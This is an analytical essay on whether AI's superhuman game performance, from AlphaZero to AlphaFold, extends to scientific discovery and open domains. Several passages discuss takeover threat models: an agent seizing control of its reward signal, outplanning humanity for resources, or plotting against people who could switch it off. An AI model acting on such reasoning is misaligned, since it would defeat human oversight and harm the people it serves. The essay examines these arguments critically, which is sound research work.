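# Evidence from AI-driven scientific discovery on superhuman performance outside games

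## From games to science: the question and its terms

Computer programs have played chess better than the best human players since around the turn of the century, and Go since 2016. AI systems have since begun to produce scientific results, including predicted protein structures, faster algorithms, proofs of open mathematical problems, lists of possible new materials, and hypotheses for biologists to test. Some arguments that advanced AI could end in catastrophe assume that superhuman performance in games will carry over to the real world, so that an artificial agent would out-predict and out-plan the people trying to control it. Science is a good place to check that assumption because scientists work on problems that nobody has solved yet, and their claims are eventually tested by experiment or proof.

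### What AlphaGo and AlphaZero did

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. Both see the whole board, so a program could in principle find perfect play by following every sequence of moves to its end, but there are too many sequences to follow. According to a University of Alberta course page, a player has about 250 moves to choose from and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives about $10^{360}$ sequences.

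AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, got around this with two neural networks. One proposed plausible moves to narrow the search, and the other estimated who would win from a given position so that the search could stop early. AlphaGo learned first from games between human experts and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself, as DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). It beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in a match in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, according to Fast Company Middle East (2026).

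Its successor AlphaZero did without the human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and no advice on how to play them. A network with parameters $\theta$ reads a position and returns a list of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a number $v$, its estimate of the final result. To pick a move in training, the program runs 800 simulated continuations, steered by $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$. The moves that the search visits most often give a better list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules fix the result $z$: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to shrink

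$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2.$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ is large when the estimate missed the actual result. The term with $\log \mathbf{p}$ is large when the network's first guesses at good moves differ from the search's output, and $c\|\theta\|^2$ keeps the parameters small. Better guesses improve the search, which gives the network better targets, and the cycle repeats. For chess, this cycle ran through 44 million games in nine hours.

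The trained AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It lost eight of 100 games to the shogi champion program Elmo and beat an earlier version of itself at Go by 60 games to 40. All these opponents were programs, so the evidence that AlphaZero plays better than people is indirect and depends on those programs already doing so. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, which means that most of its strength came from choosing which positions to examine.

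*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. AlphaZero was general only in its training method, which carried over from Go to chess, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game.

### What games provide

That recipe depends on four features of games. The rules are fixed, so what the program learns in training still holds in a match. The program also has a perfect simulator. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero "perfect knowledge of the game rules", which it used to work out the position after any sequence of moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. However far ahead it looked, it could be wrong only about which moves the opponent would choose, not about their effect on the board. Practice is almost unlimited, because losing a training game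 uses only a little computing time. Finally, the score is unambiguous, because the rules define checkmate as a win.

DeepMind looked for scientific problems with the same features. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Hassabis listed what makes a problem suitable for AI: a massive space of combinations to search, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. He repeated the list in a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), and added that all the problems his company tries to work on have these features. The best-known result of this approach is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

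This affects how far one can generalise from the successes. If a laboratory chooses problems because they resemble games, the successes it reports will be on game-like problems, and its record will contain little information about the problems it passed over.

### The step from the board to the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess engine exceeds human performance in only one domain. Much of the argument about AI risk concerns agents that do so in virtually all of them, and writers often use chess to explain what facing such an agent would be like. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles about AI alignment, points out that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the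 IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue. Yet a person who cannot predict a single move can still be confident about who will win. A long record of games supports that confidence in chess, but confidence about the winner of a contest over money, power stations or public opinion needs other evidence.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make this step an explicit assumption in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an agent that learns its goal from reward signals. No observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal is the signal itself, so the agent has reason to seize control of whatever sends the signal. The argument uses six assumptions to conclude that this would lead to catastrophe. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably "beat a suboptimal agent in a game, if winning is possible",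 where the suboptimal agent is humanity. In a popular version for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter describe the contest as a competition for all the usable energy on Earth, and again explicitly assume that advanced agents would win head to head.

Cohen defended the six assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He writes that the relevant game is "controlling resources and infrastructure", and he allows a deliberately generous 5 per cent chance that the sixth assumption fails for even one in a hundred of the agents he means. But he defines those agents as AI capable enough to take over the world if it wanted to, and he concedes that the assumption then amounts to little more than the claim that such an AI is a coherent idea. On that definition, no laboratory result could count against the assumption. Scientific results can still help show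 whether AI systems are approaching that level, and whether winning at well-defined tasks is a sign of it.

Cohen's first assumption, that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do, is closer to laboratory evidence, since forming such hypotheses is a fair description of research. Other writers on risk also name abilities that board games do not exercise. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* includes working backwards from goals to actions by predicting which actions lead to which futures. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* adds persuasion, coalition building, and planning and gathering resources over years while circumstances change. AlphaZero also looked ahead, but it could work out the results of its moves from the rules of chess. An agent in the world has to learn what its actions would do from limited and partly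 misleading data.

Cohen is aware of the gap. He describes AlphaFold and AlphaTensor (a DeepMind system that searches for ways to multiply matrices) as working in small toy worlds, and notes that people chose these worlds because they saw that the solutions would be useful outside them. He expects any AI strong enough to be dangerous to find such toy problems itself, and to do so better than people. This is a forecast, but it suggests looking for evidence of systems that choose problems as well as solve them.

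### Six terms

- A system is *superhuman* at a task when it does better than the best human experts, working with their usual tools, on the same task. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins has to beat structural biologists who have their own modelling software. Beating biologists with pencil and paper would not count.
- *Foresight* is saying correctly, before a test or an action, what will happen or which option will work. A chemist shows it by writing down which of ten recipes will yield a compound before heating any of them.
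- A *verifier* is a procedure that determines whether, or how well, a candidate answer meets the goal. Examples are a program that checks every step of a formal proof, a program that times an algorithm, and a laboratory assay that measures whether a molecule kills a bacterium. The proof checker is fast and almost never wrong about the statement in front of it, while the assay can take days and can mislead.
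- In a *well-specified subproblem*, someone has fixed the goal, the allowed answers and the verifier before the work starts. "Multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with as few multiplications as possible" is one.
- In an *open domain*, nobody has the goal, the relevant facts and the test of success fully in hand at the outset, and feedback is slow, costly or noisy. Finding a treatment for Alzheimer's disease is an example: researchers disagree about the causes and about which measurements show improvement, and a trial takes years.
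- *Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Predicting the moment at which a single radioactive atom will decay offers none, since physics supplies a half-life and no forecaster can improve on it.

An intelligence can outperform people in a domain only as far as the domain leaves room for better performance. In *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry last updated in 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky ranks performance in a domain from subhuman through par-human, weakly superhuman and strongly superhuman to optimal, where nothing could do better. A superintelligence cannot beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe, because the person can force a draw. Chess left room to improve on the best people, and AlphaZero's match with Stockfish showed that there was also room to improve on the best conventional program. How much room there is in forecasting a drug's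 side effects or a rival's next decision is an empirical question, and the answer may differ greatly between domains.

Open domains also contain well-specified subproblems. For example, determining whether a molecule binds to a given protein is a small, checkable part of finding a treatment. A system can be superhuman at this task without being better than a good pharmacologist at finding treatments.

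### Searching, predicting and choosing the question

News reports use the word "discovery" for at least three different achievements. One is finding an answer by generating many attempts and checking them. A program that generates a million candidates and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest may find something no person would ever have found. This does not show foresight, because a program that could predict the best candidate would not need to generate the others.

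Predicting an outcome before any test is harder to fake than succeeding by trial and error, and more useful where tests are expensive or mistakes can't be undone. For example, an AI agent plotting against people who could still shut it down could not rely on trial and error, because one failed plot might lead them to switch it off.

Most systems mix search and prediction, and the number of attempts gives a rough measure of the mixture. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions per second than Stockfish, which is evidence that its network predicted well which lines deserved attention. The most famous example of such prediction is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake and which helped decide the game about a hundred moves later. Hassabis calls it "incredible foresight". A single move that its makers singled out after a victory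 is weak evidence by itself. The victories are stronger evidence, because a program that misjudged positions would not have beaten Lee four times. AlphaGo's foresight was real within Go, a game in which the program could compute every consequence of a move.

AlphaZero played no part in choosing a question worth asking. "Asking the right question is the hardest part of science", Hassabis says in his conversation with Manyika. He proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Another test is whether a system could invent a game as elegant as Go, instead of a new strategy within it. In early 2026, he said current systems would clearly fail the relativity test, an admission made somewhat more credible by the fact that he runs a company that builds such systems. There is also a practical difficulty, because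 the worth of a question can't be verified quickly. Researchers can take decades to find out which problems in their field mattered.

### Four questions for each case

1. Did the system make its prediction before anyone knew the result? If so, the case is a *prospective test*. In a *rediscovery test*, researchers ask the system for a result that some of them already know but have not published. The danger there is *leakage*: the answer, or much of it, may have reached the system through its training data, its sources or the wording of the prompt.
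2. Was the comparison with strong human experts? Beating older software, students or random guesses shows progress, but it does not show superhuman performance.
3. Who checked the result? A proof checker or a rival laboratory gives more assurance than the developers' own judgement, above all where the verifier is noisy and leaves room for interpretation.
4. How many attempts failed? The *hit rate* is the share of tested candidates that succeed, and it means little without the rate for a comparison group. One success in ten is impressive if chemists' own picks succeed once in a hundred, and disappointing if they succeed once in five.

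AlphaGo's match in Seoul does well on all four, and few scientific results have so complete a record. The program committed to each move before the outcome existed, and its opponent was among the strongest players alive. The rules decided the winner in public, and the program's one loss in five games is public knowledge.

Evidence from science comes in several kinds. In blind contests, organisers withhold measured protein structures until the predictions are in. Automated searches such as AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind agent that writes and improves computer code, generate many candidates and score them with a program. Mathematicians use proof checkers to confirm machine-written proofs of previously open problems. In materials science, models propose compounds and robotic laboratories try to make them. AI co-scientist tools built on language models propose hypotheses, which researchers compare with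 unpublished findings or test at the bench. Controlled comparisons give AI systems and human researchers the same task under similar conditions. The last kind is results from practical use, such as drug trials, algorithms running in data centres and the published output of scientists who have adopted the tools. These results take longest to arrive and come closest to the open world that the risk arguments are about.

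## Arguments about why automatic checking matters

Researchers disagree about whether success at well-specified subproblems should carry over to open domains, and much of the disagreement is about verifiers. They differ over how many important tasks have a good verifier, how much room a task leaves to outperform people, and whether anyone can build a verifier where none exists. Each position implies where AI systems should succeed and fail in science.

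### Generate and test

A generate-and-test system produces many candidates, runs a verifier on each and keeps those that pass. Suppose a program proposes 10,000 molecules, of which 10 do what a chemist wants. A perfect verifier returns only those 10, even if the program generated its proposals at random.

Now suppose the verifier passes all 10 good molecules but also wrongly passes 1 per cent of the failures. There are 9,990 failures, so about 100 of them get through. The list grows to about 110, of which 9 per cent are real, and a laboratory that can afford to test 20 of them should expect about two successes. In general, if a share $s$ of all candidates work and the verifier passes every one of those plus a share $f$ of the failures, the share of real successes on the list is

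$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)f}.$$

An error rate of 1 per cent is ten times the success rate here. If only one molecule in 10,000 worked, 99 per cent of the molecules the same verifier accepted would be failures. Searches for very rare successes therefore need very accurate verifiers.

Still, the flawed verifier is useful. Twenty molecules picked at random would give 0.02 successes on average, so two successes in 20 would show that the verifier has some ability to predict laboratory results. When the verifier's check is itself the final test, as with a proof checker, a pass involves no prediction.

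An AI system can make many failed attempts when each one uses only computing time, whereas the same failure rate in chemistry experiments could be too expensive. ČT24's *AI zkusila vyřešit Riemannovu hypotézu* (2026), a Czech news report, relays Anthropic's account of setting an unreleased Claude model to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. Two of them found the key ideas behind a partial result, while 30 followed approaches that failed.

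Even a perfect verifier checks only the statement it is given. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out that Lean, the software many mathematicians use to check proofs, confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. A person has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. This is a limited job for a famous conjecture, but writing the statement for "a safe and effective treatment" would be a large part of the research.

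### Which tasks suit the method

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how easily its solutions can be checked. He names five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's true quality, and the verifier can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, one of AlphaEvolve's problems, has all five. A new diet has almost none, since anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that benefits people.

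Automatic checking helps with training as well as search. A neural network learns from graded attempts, and a fast verifier can grade many of them. AlphaZero learned from millions of finished games, and afterwards it could judge a position without playing it out. Fast checking during training can therefore teach a network to predict results before they are checked, at least on similar problems.

Nobody has measured the proportionality in Wei's rule. Its stronger version, that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify", is hard to refute because any task AI fails to solve could be called impossible. Wei's forecast is more definite. He expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years, and expects its abilities to be uneven, with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. In science, that would mean AI achieves superhuman results in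 designing algorithms well before it does in nutrition.

Hassabis's three conditions for a suitable problem (a massive space of combinations, a clear objective, and either ample data or an accurate simulator) overlap with this rule but lead to a different prediction where new tests are slow and existing data is plentiful. The huge space is a reason to expect room to improve on human performance, because people can examine only a small part of it. The clear objective makes a verifier possible. The third condition lets old measurements replace new tests. Measuring a protein's structure in the laboratory is slow, so protein folding would fail Wei's requirement of speed if every guess needed a fresh experiment. But biologists had already measured many structures, and a program in training can compare its guesses with those. If Hassabis's conditions are right, we should expect foresight in fields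 with large archives of reliable measurements, even where each new test is slow, and much less where the archives are small.

*Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay from Hassabis's company, Google DeepMind, that draws on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers, argues that AI agents have made ideas easy to produce, but testing them remains slow and expensive outside mathematics and computer science. An agent can propose a genetic lead for reversing the ageing of cells, but it cannot determine definitively whether the lead works. In materials science, the candidates that score highest in an automated search are only leads until someone makes and measures them. In the molecule example, a better generator might produce a million candidates instead of 10,000, but the laboratory could still test only 20. With the same success rate and verifier, it would still expect two successes.

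The essay predicts that untested proposals will accumulate and that laboratory capacity will limit how fast discoveries are confirmed. It calls for governments to fund more testing facilities, which would benefit a company whose tools produce the proposals. However, in describing this bottleneck, the essay also acknowledges the limits of those tools.

### How much room there is above people

A verifier can pick out superhuman answers only if the task leaves room for them. Forecasting shows how noise can use up that room. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

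$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

If an event's true chance is 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and expects a Brier score of 0.21, while a person who says 0.6 expects 0.22. The 0.21 is noise that no skill can remove, so the person is already within 0.01 of the best possible expected score.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of the world is like this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that machines dominate chess because people are slow, and that speed matters little in most real-world tasks. AlphaZero's victory over the much faster Stockfish only partly fits this explanation. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.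 On a podcast from the digital-rights group EFF, Narayanan says that chess programs reached parity with people and then very quickly went far beyond them, a pattern he rejects as a general model.

One reply is that small gains add up. Suppose a contract costs 60 pence and pays £1 if an event with a 0.7 chance happens. A buyer who knows the true chance expects to make 10 pence. Over 1,000 independent bets, the expected profit is £100 with a standard deviation of about £14.50, so a loss is almost impossible. The buyer's forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score only 0.01 better than the 0.6 implied by the price, but that is enough for a reliable profit if there are many independent decisions. The same advantage would help much less in a single confrontation.

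A second reply is that the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster can know. Suppose the events that everyone gives a 0.7 chance are of two kinds, half with a chance of 0.95 and half with a chance of 0.45. A model that can tell them apart would score about 0.15 on average, well below the supposed floor of 0.21, because some of what looked like noise was missing information.

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how much room there is to improve on current forecasts. Alexander considers a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent on sports results and cinema takings. He answers that sports leagues work hard to keep matches unpredictable. In sport, skilled forecasting improved the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, by 0.04 compared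 with saying 50 per cent every time. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professionals improved it by 0.13. Using several analogies, including the gap between people and programs at chess, he estimates that when a market gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that then happens, the best possible forecaster would have given it 54 to 62 per cent on average. He calls the arithmetic rough, and the analogies could easily be wrong. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70 per cent.

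Forecasting contests are already testing Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) treats their prediction as a test case for that view, which would gain support if AI forecasters matched the best people and then stopped improving. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) similarly finds that results on a larger benchmark fit parity with superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) better than an AI lead.

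Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes even that. On questions taken from prediction markets, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* puts the superforecasters' Brier score at about 0.039 and the best AI system's at 0.059 (lower is better). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that forecasts by the language model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. The company has an obvious interest, but its objection about copying is serious, because a system that repeats the market's price can match skilled people without any foresight of its own. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related objection to claims of parity from studies that test AI on events that are already over, since information about the outcomes can leak into the test.

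*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the website LessWrong, nevertheless counts the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that have failed or soon will. For forecasting, these results support at most the claim that the prediction will soon fail, and that claim relies on extending a trend. The forecasting contests are also only partly an open domain, because although the facts are uncertain and the answer arrives late, someone else has chosen the question and specified what counts as an answer.

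### Long plans and slow experiments

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that the room for better performance also shrinks as goals extend further into the future. They separate short-term goals, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, which others can evaluate on its own merits, from long-term goals, such as a company's strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until the company has carried it out. Detailed weather models predict the next few days much better than simple ones, but further ahead their advantage shrinks until a rule of thumb does as well. Barak and Edelman expect the same of companies and countries, where many unpredictable people interact. They conclude that an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive.

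They also argue that delayed rewards make training harder. If a system receives a reward only after $H$ steps, and each step has a chance $d$ of leading to a dead end, then only a share $(1-d)^H$ of its attempts earn any reward. With $d$ at 5 per cent, 60 per cent of attempts earn a reward when it takes ten steps, but only 0.6 per cent do when it takes a hundred. AlphaZero could cope with long games because chess allows few moves at each turn and because a program can go back to an earlier position and try again, which is impossible when running a company.

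The essay's evidence from human careers is weaker. In Swedish army tests, doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average and chief executives of large firms about 0.85. The essay takes this as a sign that long-range decisions depend less on processing information. But differences among people may be a poor guide to a system well outside the human range. One reader commented that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan with a large advantage. Another objected to treating research as short-term work, citing the Poincaré conjecture. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it long before it was clear that the approach would succeed, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof.

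Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people in at least some components of scientific discovery, so superhuman results on the parts of research that can be graded would not contradict their view. A better test would be whether AI systems choose research programmes that produce valuable results years later, and do so better than scientists who also have AI tools. They consider the comparison with AI-assisted people the relevant one for loss of human control, because people would use every tool they had.

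Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees about some of the limits but expects them to loosen. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asks how much a task gains from extra intelligence when everything else stays the same. More intelligence may not help if something else is in short supply, just as more pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes. He lists five limits on the gain: the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic complexity, human constraints such as laws, and physics. He writes that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, only marginally further ahead than people or computers can today.

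But intelligence can also produce new instruments and methods. Amodei estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks more talent could raise their rate tenfold or more. One of his reasons is that the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that the discoveries depend on skill. Another is that many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for general gene editing.

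The CRISPR case supports the claim that someone with better judgement could sometimes get more out of existing facts, but it was chosen in hindsight, without counting the equally plausible ideas that went nowhere. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay, thinks Amodei is too cautious and doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of his bottlenecks. That doubt is fair, but it doesn't show how to get around them. Unlike other views, Amodei's predicts that AI systems will be especially good at inventing experimental methods.

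### From proofs to anything testable

Yudkowsky's argument can hold even if there is a sharp divide between checkable and uncheckable tasks. In November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude produced a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should extend to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", in a remark quoted in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. He added that making AI better at making AI is, unfortunately, testable. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that may lead to weapons-grade material. If AI systems became superhuman at improving AI, the improved systems might then manage tasks that are hard to check.

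Much depends on how much of AI development can be tested automatically. A program can time a training run or score a model on a benchmark, but the scores may not measure what people want from the model. In a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and the people who wrote a scenario of very rapid AI progress expect existing benchmarks to saturate by 2028 without high scores translating into the automation of real-world tasks. The agreement is notable because the two sides are opponents, but it covers only the period before any strong form of artificial general intelligence appears.

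Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) replies to Yudkowsky that the intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI could then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. But the article concedes that improving AI models seems similar to the optimisation involved in the proof, so it does not rebut the most worrying part of his claim. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, reports a more far-reaching suggestion that a system that becomes extremely good at checkable tasks may develop general skills that let it make progress in other areas with little feedback.

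Yudkowsky's remark could be right even if this last suggestion is wrong. A series of superhuman results on proofs and algorithms would support the remark, but support for the suggestion would require a system to make good predictions on a kind of task for which it had no verifier in training.

### Can people build verifiers for open domains?

The main objection to a sharp divide between problems that can be checked automatically and those that can't is that people can make a problem easier to check. Wei points out that work done in advance can make checking easy, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition or a thorough set of test cases does for a program. Scientists can do such work by writing a simulator, training a model to grade candidates, or finding a proxy assay, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about. For instance, a molecule's effect on cancer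 cells in a dish can stand in for its effect on patients. Amodei expects AI to help, perhaps by developing methods that let researchers learn from cells what they now learn only from live animals.

Robotic laboratories instead run real experiments in greater numbers, though not always faster. Google DeepMind notes that they are expensive, early in development and suitable only for some fields, and that cell lines still need time to grow. Simulators and proxies are faster because they skip the real experiment, so their results can differ from those it would produce.

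The counter-objection is that a heavy search will exploit those differences. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Simply picking the top scorer is enough to cause a problem. Suppose the true quality of candidates and the random error added by a proxy both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top scorer among 100 candidates scores about 3.5 and has a true quality of about 1.8, while the top scorer among 10,000 scores about 5.4 and has a true quality of about 2.7. Searching harder still finds better candidates here, but the proxy overstates the winner's quality by more.

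Training against a flawed verifier can do more damage. In the molecule example, the verifier passed 10 successes and about 100 failures. A generator rewarded for every pass would receive about ten times as many rewards for failures as for working molecules. If the failures that pass have something in common, the generator can learn to produce more of them, and the 1 per cent error rate no longer holds.

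In a footnote about bridges, Barak and Edelman acknowledge that an AI trained on a set of engineering tests might over-optimise against them. They think regularisation, a family of techniques that limit how closely a system fits its training signal, can probably deal with this, but they cite no experiment. One common form penalises solutions that differ greatly from familiar ones, which would also discourage the unfamiliar solutions that a search for discoveries is meant to find.

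A more direct remedy is to compare the verifier regularly with a slow but trustworthy test. The laboratory makes 20 of the molecules, records which ones work, and uses the results to correct the verifier. This quickly exposes a useless verifier, because its picks would be no better than random and would almost never succeed. Improving a fairly good verifier takes longer. Doubling its hit rate would raise the number of successes in 20 from about two to between three and four, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. The boundary can therefore move much faster where a trustworthy test takes hours than where it requires a ten-year trial.

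The ability to influence human behaviour is even harder to test, because a reliable test may be unethical to run. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a study of AI persuasion in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others gave up at most a £20 bonus to charity. These tests are proxies for getting people to do something dangerous, but a high score doesn't show that a system could do that. Training an AI system on small, harmless acts of persuasion would leave the same uncertainty about its abilities.

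## AlphaFold and blind tests of protein structure prediction

Protein folding has the kind of large archive of past measurements that Hassabis looks for in a problem. Researchers also hold a prediction contest every two years, in which the answers stay secret until the predictions are in. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin. This result is the strongest evidence so far that an AI system can predict something about nature better than human experts can. Later tests have shown the limits of this ability.

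### The problem and the archive

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which living things commonly use 20 kinds. A gene specifies their order. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the cell. Protein structure prediction is the problem of working out this shape from the order of the amino acids alone.

Folding is a physical process, so one way to predict a protein's structure is to simulate the forces between its atoms. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper that describes AlphaFold 2, explains that this takes too much computing even for moderate-sized proteins. *Starting at Go* recounts that by about 2010 researchers had begun to use evidence from evolution instead. Two amino acids far apart in the chain may touch in the folded protein.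 If a mutation makes one bulkier, a change in the other can make room for it, so related proteins tend to differ in both places or in neither. Pairs that vary together across many related proteins are therefore likely to be neighbours in the folded shape.

Experimenters deposit the protein structures they measure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Determining a single structure can take months or years. By 2021, experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 distinct proteins, while billions of protein sequences were known. AlphaFold was trained on the measured structures, and it uses the sequences as clues to the structures of proteins that nobody has measured.

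### How the contest works

The contest is called CASP, short for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, and has run every two years since 1994. Experimenters tell the organisers about structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. The organisers release the sequences, and groups typically have three weeks to return their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the parts they judge and publishes all the predictions and scores, so a group cannot hide its failures.

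This design gives a fair comparison on the same targets, and it rules out the simplest form of leakage, because no public database contains the answers. Most of the targets are also harder to predict than the average recently solved structure in the archive.

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted shape over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, going by one carbon atom in each. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

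$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

If 80 per cent of the atoms are within 1 Å, 92 per cent within 2 Å, 98 per cent within 4 Å and all within 8 Å, the score is the average of the four percentages, 92.5.

A stray section has a limited effect on GDT, because an atom 9 Å out of place lowers the score no more than one 50 Å out. Another common measure, the root-mean-square deviation, is the square root of the average squared error, so a few large errors can dominate it. If 99 of a protein's 100 amino acids are 1 Å off and the last is 30 Å off, the GDT score is 99, which looks almost perfect, but the root-mean-square deviation is about 3.2 Å.

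### From a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold 2 first searches sequence databases for relatives of the target protein. It stacks them in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each related protein and a column for each position in the chain. One of the databases Jumper and colleagues used covers about 2.2 billion sequences. If the Protein Data Bank has structures of close relatives, the program can also use a few of them.

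A network called the Evoformer then works on the alignment together with a second table, which has an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. In each of its 48 blocks, the alignment updates the pair table, and the pair table in turn affects how the network reads the alignment. The pair table has to describe something that can exist in three dimensions. For any three positions $i$, $j$ and $k$, the distances between them must satisfy

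$$d_{ij} \le d_{ik} + d_{kj}.$$

If position 10 is close to position 50, and position 50 is close to position 90, then position 10 cannot be far from position 90. The network revises its entry for each pair of positions using the entries that link both to a third position, which makes consistent geometry easier to learn.

Next, a structure module turns the pair table into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid body, starts them all at the same point and moves them into place over several rounds. The chain can break during these moves, so every part can shift at once without dragging the others. The program then feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process, for four passes in all.

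Jumper and colleagues trained extra modules to read out the structure after every block of the network, which gave 192 snapshots for each protein. For the protein LmrP, the network reached the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it kept rearranging the structure through nearly all of them. This resembles a search, but the network never checks a predicted structure against a measurement of the protein.

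The measurements came in during training, when the network learned from structures that the archive had released by 30 April 2018. The main penalty for errors was roughly

$$L = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \min\left(\left\|\mathbf{x}_i^{(k)} - \mathbf{y}_i^{(k)}\right\|,\; c\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(k)}$ is the predicted position of atom $i$ as seen from amino acid $k$, $\mathbf{y}_i^{(k)}$ is its measured position from the same viewpoint, and $c$ is a cap that keeps one badly misplaced region from dominating the penalty. A mirror image of the protein would have the right distances between atoms, but their positions would be wrong from these viewpoints, so the penalty also trains the network to distinguish a protein from its mirror image. The developers then used a trained network to predict shapes for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions,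 and trained a new network on those along with the measured structures.

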